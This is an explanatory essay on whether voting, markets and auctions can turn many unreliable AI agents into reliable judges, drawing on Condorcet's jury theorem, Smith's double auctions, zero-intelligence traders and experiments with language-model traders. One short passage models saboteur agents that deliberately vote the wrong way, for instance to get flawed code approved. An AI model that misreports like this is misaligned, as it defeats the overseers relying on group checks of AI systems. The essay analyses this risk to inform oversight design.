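# Can Groups of Unreliable AI Agents Produce Reliable Judgments?

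## What it means to aggregate unreliable judgments

An aggregation mechanism is a rule that turns many agents' votes, bids or reports into one collective output. Juries use majority voting, for example, and stock exchanges use a rule that turns thousands of orders into a price. The collective output can be far better than a typical input. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, retell the standard example. In 1907 Francis Galton examined fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their median was within 0.8% of the true weight, even though the guesses varied widely.

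Developers now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can answer questions, write code or trade. They ask many agents the same question and take a vote, let agents trade with one another, or have some agents check the work of others. Any single agent may be wrong, biased or misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of the person relying on it. If one of these mechanisms could produce a trustworthy answer from such agents, people could give a group of them work that they would not trust to any one, including judging other AI systems. Whether a mechanism can do this depends on how the agents are unreliable and what it has to settle.

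### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics starts with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. A group of *n* voters, with *n* odd, chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter is right with the same probability *p*. The voters are also independent: learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

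$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* large enough to make a majority. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, a little better than one voter alone. Larger groups do much better if *p* is above one half.

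| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The right-hand column comes from the same formula. As a group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, and the majority is right only if that share is above one half. Voting therefore amplifies a slight tendency towards error as much as a slight tendency towards the truth. If each voter is right 45% of the time, no larger panel is more accurate than a single voter.

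This reversal can also affect voters who are right more often than not, because they can do worse than a coin flip on particular questions, such as the verdict in a trial where a witness seems honest but is lying. Suppose that each member of a panel is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and that one question in five is misleading. Each member is then right 78% of the time overall. By Condorcet's formula, a panel of 101 members with that accuracy would almost never be wrong. In fact, the panel will get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time, only two percentage points more often than a single member.

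The formula fails here because the voters are not independent in the sense it requires, even if they never talked to each other or saw each other's ballots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, secret ballots stop votes from influencing one another, but the voters' errors are still correlated if they share evidence, concepts or methods.

Fortuna and Bertalanič show how severe this is when all the voters are copies of one language model. As the number of copies grows, the vote converges on the answer that model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. They tested 13 models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics problems, going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. At least one of the 30 had the correct answer on 54% of the problems, against 34% for a single agent, so correct answers were often outvoted. The prompts asked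 for an answer before any reasoning, which probably understates the benefit of voting. Two of the models reasoned first anyway and gained noticeably more from voting.

### Random error, shared error and deliberate misreporting

Galton's fairgoers mostly erred in different directions, whereas a misleading witness pushes every juror the same way. An agent that aims for the wrong verdict poses a third problem, since it may be able to identify the right answer.

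For numerical estimates there is a simple way to separate random error from shared error. Let *b* be the bias that all the estimators have in common and σ² the variance of their individual scatter around it. If the scatter is independent, the average of *N* estimates has

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Suppose agents guess 20 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 30 units. The expected squared error of one guess is 400 + 900 = 1,300. For the average of a hundred guesses, it falls to 400 + 9 = 409, and more guesses can never bring it below 400. Adding agents therefore reduces random error but not shared error. It can even make matters worse, because a steadier average looks more trustworthy even when it is still 20 units too high.

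Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of a language model's error is shared by all its samples, using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody has looked up. This shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so even an unlimited number of samples could have removed only about 13%. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are absurd, but the share was still 82% when the researchers dropped the suspect questions. Mixing models helped more. A team of five small models from different developers had an error about 26% below that of its average member, because the models' biases only partly overlapped. The general remedy for shared error is to add agents or evidence that go wrong on different cases. How much language models differ in this way has to be measured. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*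 (2026), ten agents were all right or all wrong together much more often than independent agents would be.

Deliberate misreporting does not fit into the formula, because the size and direction of the error depend on the agent's goal and the aggregation rule. In the panel of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, replacing ten with saboteurs who always vote for the wrong answer lowers the majority's accuracy from 98% to about 81%. Replacing twenty lowers it to about a third. When one voter in six is a saboteur, the expected share of correct votes drops to one half. Above that proportion, adding voters in the same proportions makes the majority less accurate. Diversity does not protect against sabotage either, since a saboteur can come from any model family.

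A rule under which no participant can gain by lying might help. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if each participant does best by reporting its true preferences, whatever it expects the others to report. The classic example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains why, using reasoning from the economist William Vickrey. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. Bidding 90 instead of 100 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 90 and 100, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 110 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 100 and 110, and then the bidder wins but overpays.

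Such rules are rare. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic voting rule that uses ranked ballots and can select any of three or more options either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport. Even without a guarantee of honesty, competition can make reports more honest. The economist Vernon Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), describes a market in which buyers and sellers submitted sealed offers. At first, buyers bid so far below what they would pay, and sellers asked so far above what they would accept, that only 10 to 15% of the optimal volume was traded. Over repeated rounds, their offers became more honest for the units that mattered for the price, because anyone who held out lost the trade to a rival offering nearly the same terms. Competition has this effect only when traders face rivals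 who want the same trade and have not agreed to hold out together.

A further difficulty, which seems the most serious one for judging AI systems, is that a strategy-proof rule reveals what an agent *wants*. Majority voting between two options is already strategy-proof, but a saboteur who wants flawed code approved will sincerely vote to approve it. To get *facts* from such an agent, a mechanism has to tie the agent's reward to the truth or to something that tracks the truth, or else set the agent against advisers with opposing biases.

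### Private values, common values and the double auction

Some of the most encouraging results about groups of unreliable agents come from markets, and most of those concern allocating goods that have private values. A private value is what a good is worth to a particular trader, who knows that value. This task is quite unlike a jury's, because the aim is to get the goods to the people who value them most, not to find out a fact about the world.

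The usual institution for this is the double auction, a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. The exchange rejects a new bid unless it is higher than the best standing bid. If the new bid reaches the lowest standing ask, the two parties trade immediately at the ask price. The same rules apply to sellers in reverse. The market follows one of Smith's 1962 designs, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who can each trade one unit per round. The table ranks buyers from highest to lowest value and sellers from lowest to highest cost, in dollars. It omits the last four pairs, which would lose still more by trading.

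| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Joint gain if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 2.25 | −0.50 |

The competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. Here, that is six trades at $2.00. At $2.50, only four buyers would want a unit while eight sellers would offer one, so sellers would have reason to undercut each other. No trader can calculate the equilibrium because none can see the whole table.

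Allocative efficiency is the share of the largest possible gains from trade that a market realises. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) defines the realised gain as the sum, over completed trades, of the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price cancels out because it only moves money from buyer to seller. In the table, the largest possible gain is 7.50 dollars. If the fifth-ranked buyer and seller both fail to trade, the market realises 7.00 dollars and its efficiency is 93%. If the seventh-ranked buyer gets a unit in place of the first, 1.50 dollars of value is lost and efficiency falls to 80%.

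Because the price cancels out of the efficiency calculation, a market can be fully efficient even if its trades take place at widely different prices. High efficiency means that the right people traded, but it isn't evidence that the market price accurately estimates anything.

Traders also need very little knowledge or reasoning when values are private. A buyer who knows that a unit is worth $2.50 to her can avoid every bad purchase by refusing to pay more, without considering what the sellers know. Smith reported that as few as three or four buyers and as many sellers, each with only private information, can reach the competitive equilibrium in a wide range of settings. Even zero-intelligence traders, programs that bid at random, realise most of the possible gains if a rule stops them from trading at a loss.

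### When nobody knows the value

A common value is a fact or payoff that is the same for everyone but that each agent knows only in part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of companies bidding to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The amount of oil in the ground is the same whoever wins. Each company has its own geological tests, and each would revise its estimate if it saw a competitor's results. Whether a program contains a hidden flaw and whether a defendant is guilty are also common values.

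A bidder who does not know what the lease is worth cannot follow the simple rule that protected the buyer in the double auction, which was never to pay more than the item is worth. The company that wins the lease also tends to be the one whose tests were most over-optimistic, an effect economists call the winner's curse. A sensible bidder has to infer what others know from their bids. In the laboratory auctions of *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, where bidders had information about both kinds of value, some suffered the winner's curse, although most weighed their information roughly as rational bidders would. Even fully rational bidders do not generally achieve an efficient allocation in that setting.

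A double auction that allocates goods well when values are private does not always pool scattered information well when values are common. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1988) ran three series of double auction experiments with human traders who each held part of the information about what a security would pay. In theory, all three series should have reached the price that would hold if every trader had all the information. Two did, one in which all the traders had identical preferences and one in which they could trade a separate security for each possible state of the world. The third series had a single security and traders with differing preferences, and there the market pooled hardly any information. One plausible reason is that a high bid in such a market may come from a trader who knows something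 or from one who simply has more to gain from holding the security.

Even the successes may be less reliable than they seemed. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, failed to replicate the result under Plott and Sunder's conditions. They found robust aggregation after changing some features of the market, but concluded that aggregation is "fragile" and should be expected only in limited circumstances. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, found that prices across a large set of experimental markets reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

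AI traders have met the same obstacle. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three language-model agents pieces of information that together settled a yes-or-no question, and let them trade on the answer. When inference from the other agents' trades was easy, the median market probability of the correct answer was almost 1. In the hardest version, it was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, even though the agents' combined information still settled the question.

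## Random traders in Vernon Smith's double auction

The double auction has a much better record when traders know what a good is worth to them. That record begins in 1955, when Vernon Smith started running small classroom markets with students. More than thirty years later, two other economists replaced the students with programs that bid at random, and the programs realised almost all of the possible gains from trade. Economists still disagree about how much of this success comes from the market's rules and how much from the traders.

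### Smith's classroom markets

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten of these experiments. Smith gave each buyer a card showing the most that buyer could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least that seller could accept. Traders were to treat the difference between the number on their card and the price they traded at as their profit. Economists say such cards "induce" values and costs.

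Anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an ask, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two traders then dropped out until the next trading period, when everybody could trade again with the same card. A period lasted five to ten minutes. Traders knew the number on their own card and whatever they had heard in the room.

The first market used the eleven values and eleven costs shown earlier, for which theory predicts six trades at $2.00. Smith measured convergence by the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price rather than around their average.

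| Trading period | Trades | Average price | Standard deviation around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 24 cents |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 16 cents |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 10 cents |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 11 cents |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 7 cents |

The prices on the cards did not guarantee this outcome. Smith pointed out that the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on down the list. All eleven pairs would have traded without a loss, but the market would have realised none of the possible gains.

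In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin ran a classroom market that went worse than Smith's. He also gave students private values and costs, but let them walk around the room and haggle in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. Unlike Chamberlin, Smith made every quote public and repeated the trading period, so comparing the two experiments can't show which change mattered more. Smith thought that traders need experience, and found it hard to imagine any real market approaching equilibrium without some kind of learning.

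Smith did find signs that the rules mattered. In one market, only sellers could make offers. Five buyers paid $2.69 or more in the first period, when the equilibrium price was $2.25, and then saw later buyers pay $2.00. They then refused high offers, and prices stayed below equilibrium for three periods. When Smith let buyers make bids as well, prices moved back towards equilibrium. This was a single experiment, and Smith treated it as a reason to run more. The paper's main conclusion is that markets with few traders tend strongly towards equilibrium as long as all bids, offers and trades are public and the traders do not collude.

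Incentives mattered too. In a market where every seller had the same cost of $3.10, the sellers all held out for a higher price, and the price stayed about 20 cents above that cost. Smith reran the design with real money, including about five cents just for making a trade. By the third period, every trade took place at exactly $3.10.

### Order that nobody worked out

In his Nobel lecture forty years later, Smith used results like these to distinguish two kinds of rationality. Constructivist rationality is deliberate: people work out which action or institution would be best, then adopt it. Ecological rationality is the order that emerges as people follow rules and habits that have survived in practice, often without being able to state them. Smith gave the example of the hub airport network that American airlines developed after deregulation. It had not appeared in any of the arguments for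 deregulation. Smith doubted that a survey of airline managers or passengers could have uncovered it in 1978, because passengers did not yet know how much they would favour frequent departures.

The double auction is rational in this second sense because its traders reach an equilibrium that none of them could calculate. Smith thought economists had been slow to accept this because they need complete information to calculate an equilibrium and assumed that traders need it to reach one. In a few small experiments, markets converged more slowly, or not at all, when traders had complete information.

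The term "ecological rationality" does little to explain the phenomenon it names. Smith acknowledged that economists did not know how traders' minds and the rules of the auction jointly produce equilibrium. One way to find out is to replace the human traders with ones that act at random.

### Traders that draw their prices at random

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes how this came about. After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on program trading, Shyam Sunder designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve students, six buyers and six sellers, traded in a computerised double auction, and prices soon settled close to the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked to compete against a program written by their teacher.

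Sunder and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote a one-line trading program. As a seller, it submitted a random ask between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it submitted a random bid between zero and its value. Every price in the range was equally likely. The program had no memory and did not react to the market.

Twelve copies of this program, trading with one another, produced more erratic prices than the students had. But their allocative efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

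*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), the paper that made these traders famous, examined what the ban on loss-making trades contributes. Under the ban, buyers cannot bid above their values and sellers cannot ask less than their costs. Without it, the programs draw from the whole range of prices, regardless of their values or costs. Imposing the ban was enough to raise efficiency close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes "largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

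### Three buyers and three sellers

A small market shows why the ban has such a large effect. Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The total gain is largest when the buyers with values of 10 and 8 trade with the sellers with costs of 3 and 5, in either pairing. Their values sum to 18 and the costs to 8, so the gain is 10. Any price from 5 to 8 is an equilibrium, because two buyers want a unit and two sellers offer one.

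Now suppose the buyer at 4 first buys from the seller at 3, for a gain of 1. If the buyer at 10 then buys from the seller at 5, that trade adds 5, for a total of 6, and trading stops because the buyer at 8 can't afford the seller at 9. If instead the buyer at 8 buys from the seller at 5 and the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 9, those trades add 3 and 1, for a total of 5. Nobody loses money in either case, but the market misses about half of the possible gains. Economists call it displacement when a trader who would not trade in the best outcome takes the place of one who would.

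Random bidding makes that first trade unlikely. Let each buyer draw a bid between 0 and its value *v*, and each seller an ask between its cost *c* and a maximum price *H*. A trade needs an ask below *v* and then a bid above the ask. Adding up over all possible asks gives, for a buyer whose value exceeds the seller's cost but not *H*,

$$P(\text{trade}) = \int_c^v \frac{1}{H-c}\cdot\frac{v-a}{v}\,da = \frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(H-c)}$$

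The formula squares the gain from trade, *v* − *c*, so pairs with more to gain are much more likely to agree. These are the chances that a given buyer and seller trade when each draws one price and the maximum price is 12:

| | Seller at 3 | Seller at 5 | Seller at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 10 | 27% | 18% | 2% |
| Buyer at 8 | 17% | 8% | never |
| Buyer at 4 | 1% | never | never |

The ban rules out the three pairs marked "never", in which at least one side would have to take a loss. It also makes the two wasteful but profitable pairs rare. Suppose a program keeps picking a buyer and a seller at random, has both draw fresh prices, and stops when no profitable pair is left. Calculated over every possible order of trades, the market reaches the best outcome about 91% of the time and realises about 96% of the possible gains on average. This simplified market has no standing bids or asks,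 but the same logic applies with them.

If the ban is lifted and everyone draws prices between 0 and 12, all nine pairs are equally likely to trade. Eventually all three buyers buy and all three sellers sell. The total is then 22 − 17 = 5 however they pair up, so efficiency is always 50%. The loss from unconstrained trading therefore depends on who else is in the market. With a fourth buyer at 1 and a fourth seller at 12, the total would be −6.

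The rules of the auction limit the damage from displacement, as Sunder explains. Take a single unit that costs nothing to produce and goes to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 1, and a very large number of others value it at some lower figure β. With so many of them, the best of their random bids will be close to β. The high-value buyer bids anywhere between 0 and 1, and so loses to them with probability β. When that happens, the loss in value is 1 − β. Hence

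$$\text{expected loss} = \beta(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Rivals who value the good at very little seldom win, while those who value it almost as much as the best buyer win often but little is lost when they do. Expected efficiency can't fall below 75%, whereas giving the unit to a random buyer could bring it close to zero. Letting sellers make asks as well raises the minimum to 81% in Sunder's model, because a wasteful trade then requires a low ask as well as a low bid from the best buyer.

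Random traders can also show that a market's rules cause an effect economists had attributed to traders' behaviour. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but in laboratory markets with people it initially pushed prices down. Earlier researchers had guessed that the ceiling made sellers open with lower asks, which led buyers to open with lower bids. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, put a ceiling of 47 on a market of random traders with an equilibrium price of 46.5. The traders ignored the ceiling, and the auction rejected any bid or ask above it, but the average price fell from 46.5 to about 45. Random traders reproduced five of the seven effects seen in human markets. The other two depended on memory and on differences in bargaining skill, which the programs did not have.

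### Whether the ban belongs to the market or the traders

Gode and Sunder described the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that no market could impose it. An exchange can sensibly refuse a bid that exceeds the buyer's cash, but a buyer who values a good at $10 and has $50 to spend can bid $20. To prevent that, the organisers would have to learn what the good is worth to the buyer, who could lie about it, and then find and take any money the buyer has over $10.

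The problem is worse when buyers want several units. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4. A true budget of 14 would let the buyer pay 14 for the first unit and lose 4 on it. The random traders do well only if every bid stays below the value of the unit being bid on. Gjerstad and Shachat call this individual rationality, meaning that an agent proposes or accepts only trades that leave it no worse off. They read Gode and Sunder's results as showing how much depends on the traders, since both kinds of random trader faced the same auction and only one kind did well.

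This seems right, but Gjerstad and Shachat go too far when they add that individual rationality is sufficient for an efficient allocation. Smith's eleven pairs would all have kept to the limits on their cards and realised no gains. Gjerstad and Shachat rely on a 1975 theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, in which random but individually rational proposals lead to an efficient allocation. As LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) note in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, the theorem assumes that people can retrade without limit. The buyer at 4 could then resell to the buyer at 8 and undo the displacement, but neither Smith nor Gode and Sunder allowed resale.

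Gode and Sunder do not appear to have answered the critique directly. In their 2003 paper, they list loss avoidance as part of the traders' behaviour. They also observe that the same feature can often be described as either behaviour or a market rule. For example, sellers choose the highest bid, or the rules give the highest bid priority. In his 2022 essay, Sunder does not cite Gjerstad and Shachat, but he calls the no-loss condition a weak form of individual rationality, "almost indistinguishable" from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose. He also explicitly assumes that traders are free to refuse offers and have the judgment to avoid losses.

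The two constraints look alike in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every value and can program the limit into the software. Outside the laboratory, an exchange can decide which bids come first, but its operators can't observe what a good is worth to each trader, so the traders have to know this themselves and act on it. In a common-value market nobody fully knows the value, so the random-trader result gives little support to markets meant to find out what something is worth.

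### Prices that only seem to converge

Gode and Sunder also held that market discipline helps bring prices to equilibrium. To examine this claim, Gjerstad and Shachat compared the standard deviation of prices within a trading period. The median was 8.53 for random traders over 150 simulated periods and 1.70 for people. The human figure comes from periods 6 to 15 of each session, after the traders had practiced. Random traders don't improve with practice, so the choice of periods doesn't matter for them.

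A simple learning program had a median of 1.74, very close to the human figure. A seller using this program looks at which past asks found a buyer, estimates the chance that each possible ask will succeed, and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Buyers do the same with bids. This falls far short of full strategic reasoning but is enough to steady the price.

Gode and Sunder saw convergence because random traders' prices do narrow as a period goes on. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 are the most likely to trade first, at any price from 3 to 10. After that, only the buyer at 8 and the seller at 5 can still trade, and their price must lie between 5 and 8, which is the equilibrium range. The traders with the most room to bargain tend to leave early, and those who remain can trade only within a narrower range of prices. At the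 start of the next period, everyone returns and prices scatter again.

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, designed a market in which supply and demand never shrank. Whenever a trader used up a value or a cost, the software passed it to another trader. Sixteen undergraduates took part in each of three experiments. In the first, the equilibrium price was between 55 and 60. Prices averaged 81 over the first hundred trades and 63 over the last 93, while their variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. When the researchers ran random traders in the same environment for about 1.5 million trades, the variance was high and did not fall.

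People therefore contribute something to prices that random traders don't, but the experiment doesn't show what. A market of random traders can still allocate goods fairly well, even though any single price in it is a poor guide to the equilibrium.

### A second chance to bid

Even the efficiency result depended on a rule in Gode and Sunder's auction that cancelled every unaccepted bid and ask after each trade, so all the traders still in the market drew new prices. Gode and Sunder had presented this rule, which later researchers call resampling, as one of three choices that simplified the programming.

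LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets of 200 random traders, with and without resampling. Traders' values and costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no trader could make a loss in either version. Average efficiency over 500 runs was 91% with resampling and about 50% without it, when quotes stayed on the book until somebody accepted them. The worst run with resampling (76%) was more efficient than the best run without it (68%).

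Resampling helps because a random trader who gets only one draw may quote a price nobody accepts. A buyer who values the good at 0.9 and happens to bid 0.1 will probably never trade. With resampling, that buyer draws again after each trade until a reasonable bid comes up. Sunder's own analysis supports this, with an expected efficiency of only 50% for random traders if the auction ends after one round of bids and asks. LiCalzi and colleagues found, however, that several rules that cancel only some of the quotes do about as well as cancelling all of them.

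So loss avoidance is not sufficient, and the rules matter. LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008) had drawn that conclusion in *Zero-Intelligence Trading Without Resampling*, where they also found that the continuous double auction was more efficient than other sequential market designs, with or without resampling. More surprisingly, learning by traders raised efficiency sharply without resampling but lowered it slightly with resampling. This is probably because learning and resampling partly substitute for each other. A person whose low bid has attracted no seller will usually raise it, but a program that cannot adjust in this way needs the exchange to cancel the old bid so that it can submit a new one.

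### Buying for a later season

In all these markets, a trader only has to decide whether the current price is acceptable. Miller (2002), in *Don’t Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, tested random traders in a market where buyers also had to plan ahead. Each trading period had two seasons, and buyers could buy units in the first season to use in the second, when demand was higher. Being able to carry units over changes the equilibrium price from $1.40 in the first season and $2.00 in the second to $1.70 in both.

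Ross Miller, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith ran this market with students in the 1970s. The students carried over too few units at first, later carried over too many, and learned from both mistakes. Their efficiency was 93% in the first period and between 95% and 100% after that.

Random traders carried over every unit they could. In the first season they competed for a limited supply to meet both seasons' needs, and prices rose to a little above $2.00. In the second season new supply arrived after most of the eager buyers had bought, and the first trade averaged $1.34. Each trade was individually profitable for both sides. Average efficiency over 2,000 runs was just under 88%, and the traders would have repeated the same boom and crash indefinitely.

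To test whether the rise in demand caused the overshoot and crash, Miller made demand the same in both seasons and gave each trader a single unit per season. Random traders reached 96% efficiency in one-season markets of this kind. With two seasons, efficiency dropped to 89%, and prices still overshot and crashed. With 25 seasons, efficiency was 83%, and in a typical run the average price fell from $2.04 in the first season to about $0.90 in the last.

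In his Nobel lecture, Smith judged that Miller's two-season markets lost some efficiency, but not a substantial amount. That is a fair judgment of the allocation. But prices were nearly a fifth too high in one season and about a fifth too low in the next, so anyone who used them to plan production would have been badly misled.

Miller did not think fixing this would take much intelligence. If a market's supply and demand are set in advance, a few simple rules for shopping around and planning ahead would probably let programs trade as well as people. Miller thought it was much harder to say how much intelligence programs would need when conditions keep changing.

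## Language models in the same double auction

When Struski and colleagues put language models in Smith's first market, some of them haggled so long over the price that about half of the possible trades never happened. One might have expected the models to trade at least as efficiently as random programs because, unlike those programs, they can remember earlier rounds, raise a bid that nobody accepted and think about what a rival will do next.

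### Smith's first market with models as traders

The experiment used Smith's eleven values and eleven costs, which give an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. Struski and colleagues ran it ten times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had five rounds and 22 traders, all copies of the same model.

A round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked a trader that had not yet traded and asked whether it wanted to post a price. The trader could see its own value or cost, the best standing bid and ask, and the history of offers. Its instructions were to maximise profit and never to trade at a loss. The exchange did not enforce the rule against losses, which had made such a difference to random traders, so the models had to apply it themselves.

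This table gives the average efficiency in each round, with the average number of trades in brackets.

| Round | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% (2.6) | 79% (5.5) | 83% (5.4) |
| 2 | 59% (3.8) | 86% (5.7) | 70% (4.6) |
| 3 | 56% (3.0) | 89% (5.7) | 66% (3.9) |
| 4 | 36% (2.2) | 89% (5.8) | 58% (3.3) |
| 5 | 67% (3.5) | 91% (6.2) | 72% (4.1) |

Smith did not report efficiency, but his records are detailed enough to calculate it for the last period. There were six trades, and none of the five buyers and five sellers who should have stayed out took part. So the six buyers and six sellers who should have traded must all have done so, which makes the efficiency 100%.

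The models' prices were also more scattered than the students'. The next table shows the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, converted to cents.

| Round | Smith's students | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| 2 | 16 | 44 | 36 | 41 |
| 3 | 10 | 37 | 25 | 51 |
| 4 | 11 | 38 | 27 | 42 |
| 5 | 7 | 31 | 23 | 56 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved fairly steadily, as the students had. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, but its prices in the last round were still more than three times as scattered as the students'. These differences from the human column are too big to dismiss, even though that column comes from a single classroom session.

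An average price can be misleading. In GPT-5.4's first round it was exactly $2.00, yet the market realised less than half of the possible gains. Low volume only partly explains this. Three trades between the three top-ranked buyers and the three top-ranked sellers would have realised 80% of the gains. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades in round 3 but realised 56%, so traders with a lot to gain were often left out.

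### One cent at a time

A typical run began with one trader posting an offer that left it a reasonable profit. Other traders on the same side then improved on the offer, nearly always by one cent, the smallest possible step. A trader who did this had the best quote in the market while giving up almost no profit, but a rival could then beat it by another cent.

A trade happens only when a trader crosses the spread, which means accepting the best price on the other side instead of waiting for a better one. Gemini traders crossed when the gap between bid and ask was about 50 cents on average, while GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until it was close to zero. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, buyers crossed when the gap was around 25 cents, and sellers usually waited.

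Waiting uses up turns. If the best bid is $1.20 and the best ask is $2.80, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 160 turns, more than half of the round, before anyone has traded. Once the bid reaches $1.95 and the ask $2.05, only six buyers and six sellers can improve on them without risking a loss, but the other ten traders still use up their share of turns. In the GPT-5.4 markets, rounds ended with profitable trades still available.

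The models were told that the number of orders was capped, but not what the cap was. Smith's students had a time limit, but Smith called once or twice for final bids before closing a period, while the models got no warning that trading was about to end.

The first offer in a run also influenced the other side of the market, an effect Struski and colleagues call anchoring. When GPT-5.4's traders were second to open, buyers almost always bid their full value and sellers asked only their cost, leaving themselves no profit, even though they could have started with a less generous offer and improved it later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the side that opened first sometimes gave up all its profit instead. The first offers varied widely between runs, so anchoring probably contributed to the scatter in prices.

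GPT-5.4 mini's buyers were the main exception to the pattern of one-cent improvements. Nearly 40% of their improvements were larger than 25 cents, while over 90% of the sellers' were a single cent. Buyers' values and sellers' costs mirror each other in this market, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles. This difference would explain why prices stayed above $2.00 without collusion among the sellers. The buyers' larger steps probably also helped GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, complete the most trades. Struski and colleagues were surprised by its success, but they did not design the experiment to compare models by size.

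### How haggling can do worse than chance

Since the price only moves money between buyer and seller, haggling over it adds nothing to efficiency, and it can prevent the trade altogether.

Holding out can still make sense for the individual trader. A seller with a cost of $0.75 who sees a bid of $1.75 can make a dollar immediately. Selling at $2.00 would make $1.25, so waiting for that price is worth the risk if the chance of getting it is above 80%. But each one-cent improvement uses a turn that another pair could have used to trade, and the seller loses nothing if that pair fails to trade. When all 22 traders reason this way, the round can end before most of them have traded.

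A random trader does not hold out for a better price, because its bids don't depend on how the gain is split. If a buyer has a value of $3.25 and faces an ask of $2.25, about 31% of random bids between zero and $3.25 will be high enough to trade. A buyer who starts at $1.50 and adds a cent at a time needs 75 steps to reach the ask.

This explains how random bidding could beat careful bargaining, but nobody has shown that it would in this market. Random traders' figures close to 100% come from auctions with different values, different numbers of traders and a rule that cancelled all quotes after each trade. Random traders did much worse without that rule. Struski and colleagues compared their models with Smith's students but did not run random traders under the same 300-turn limit.

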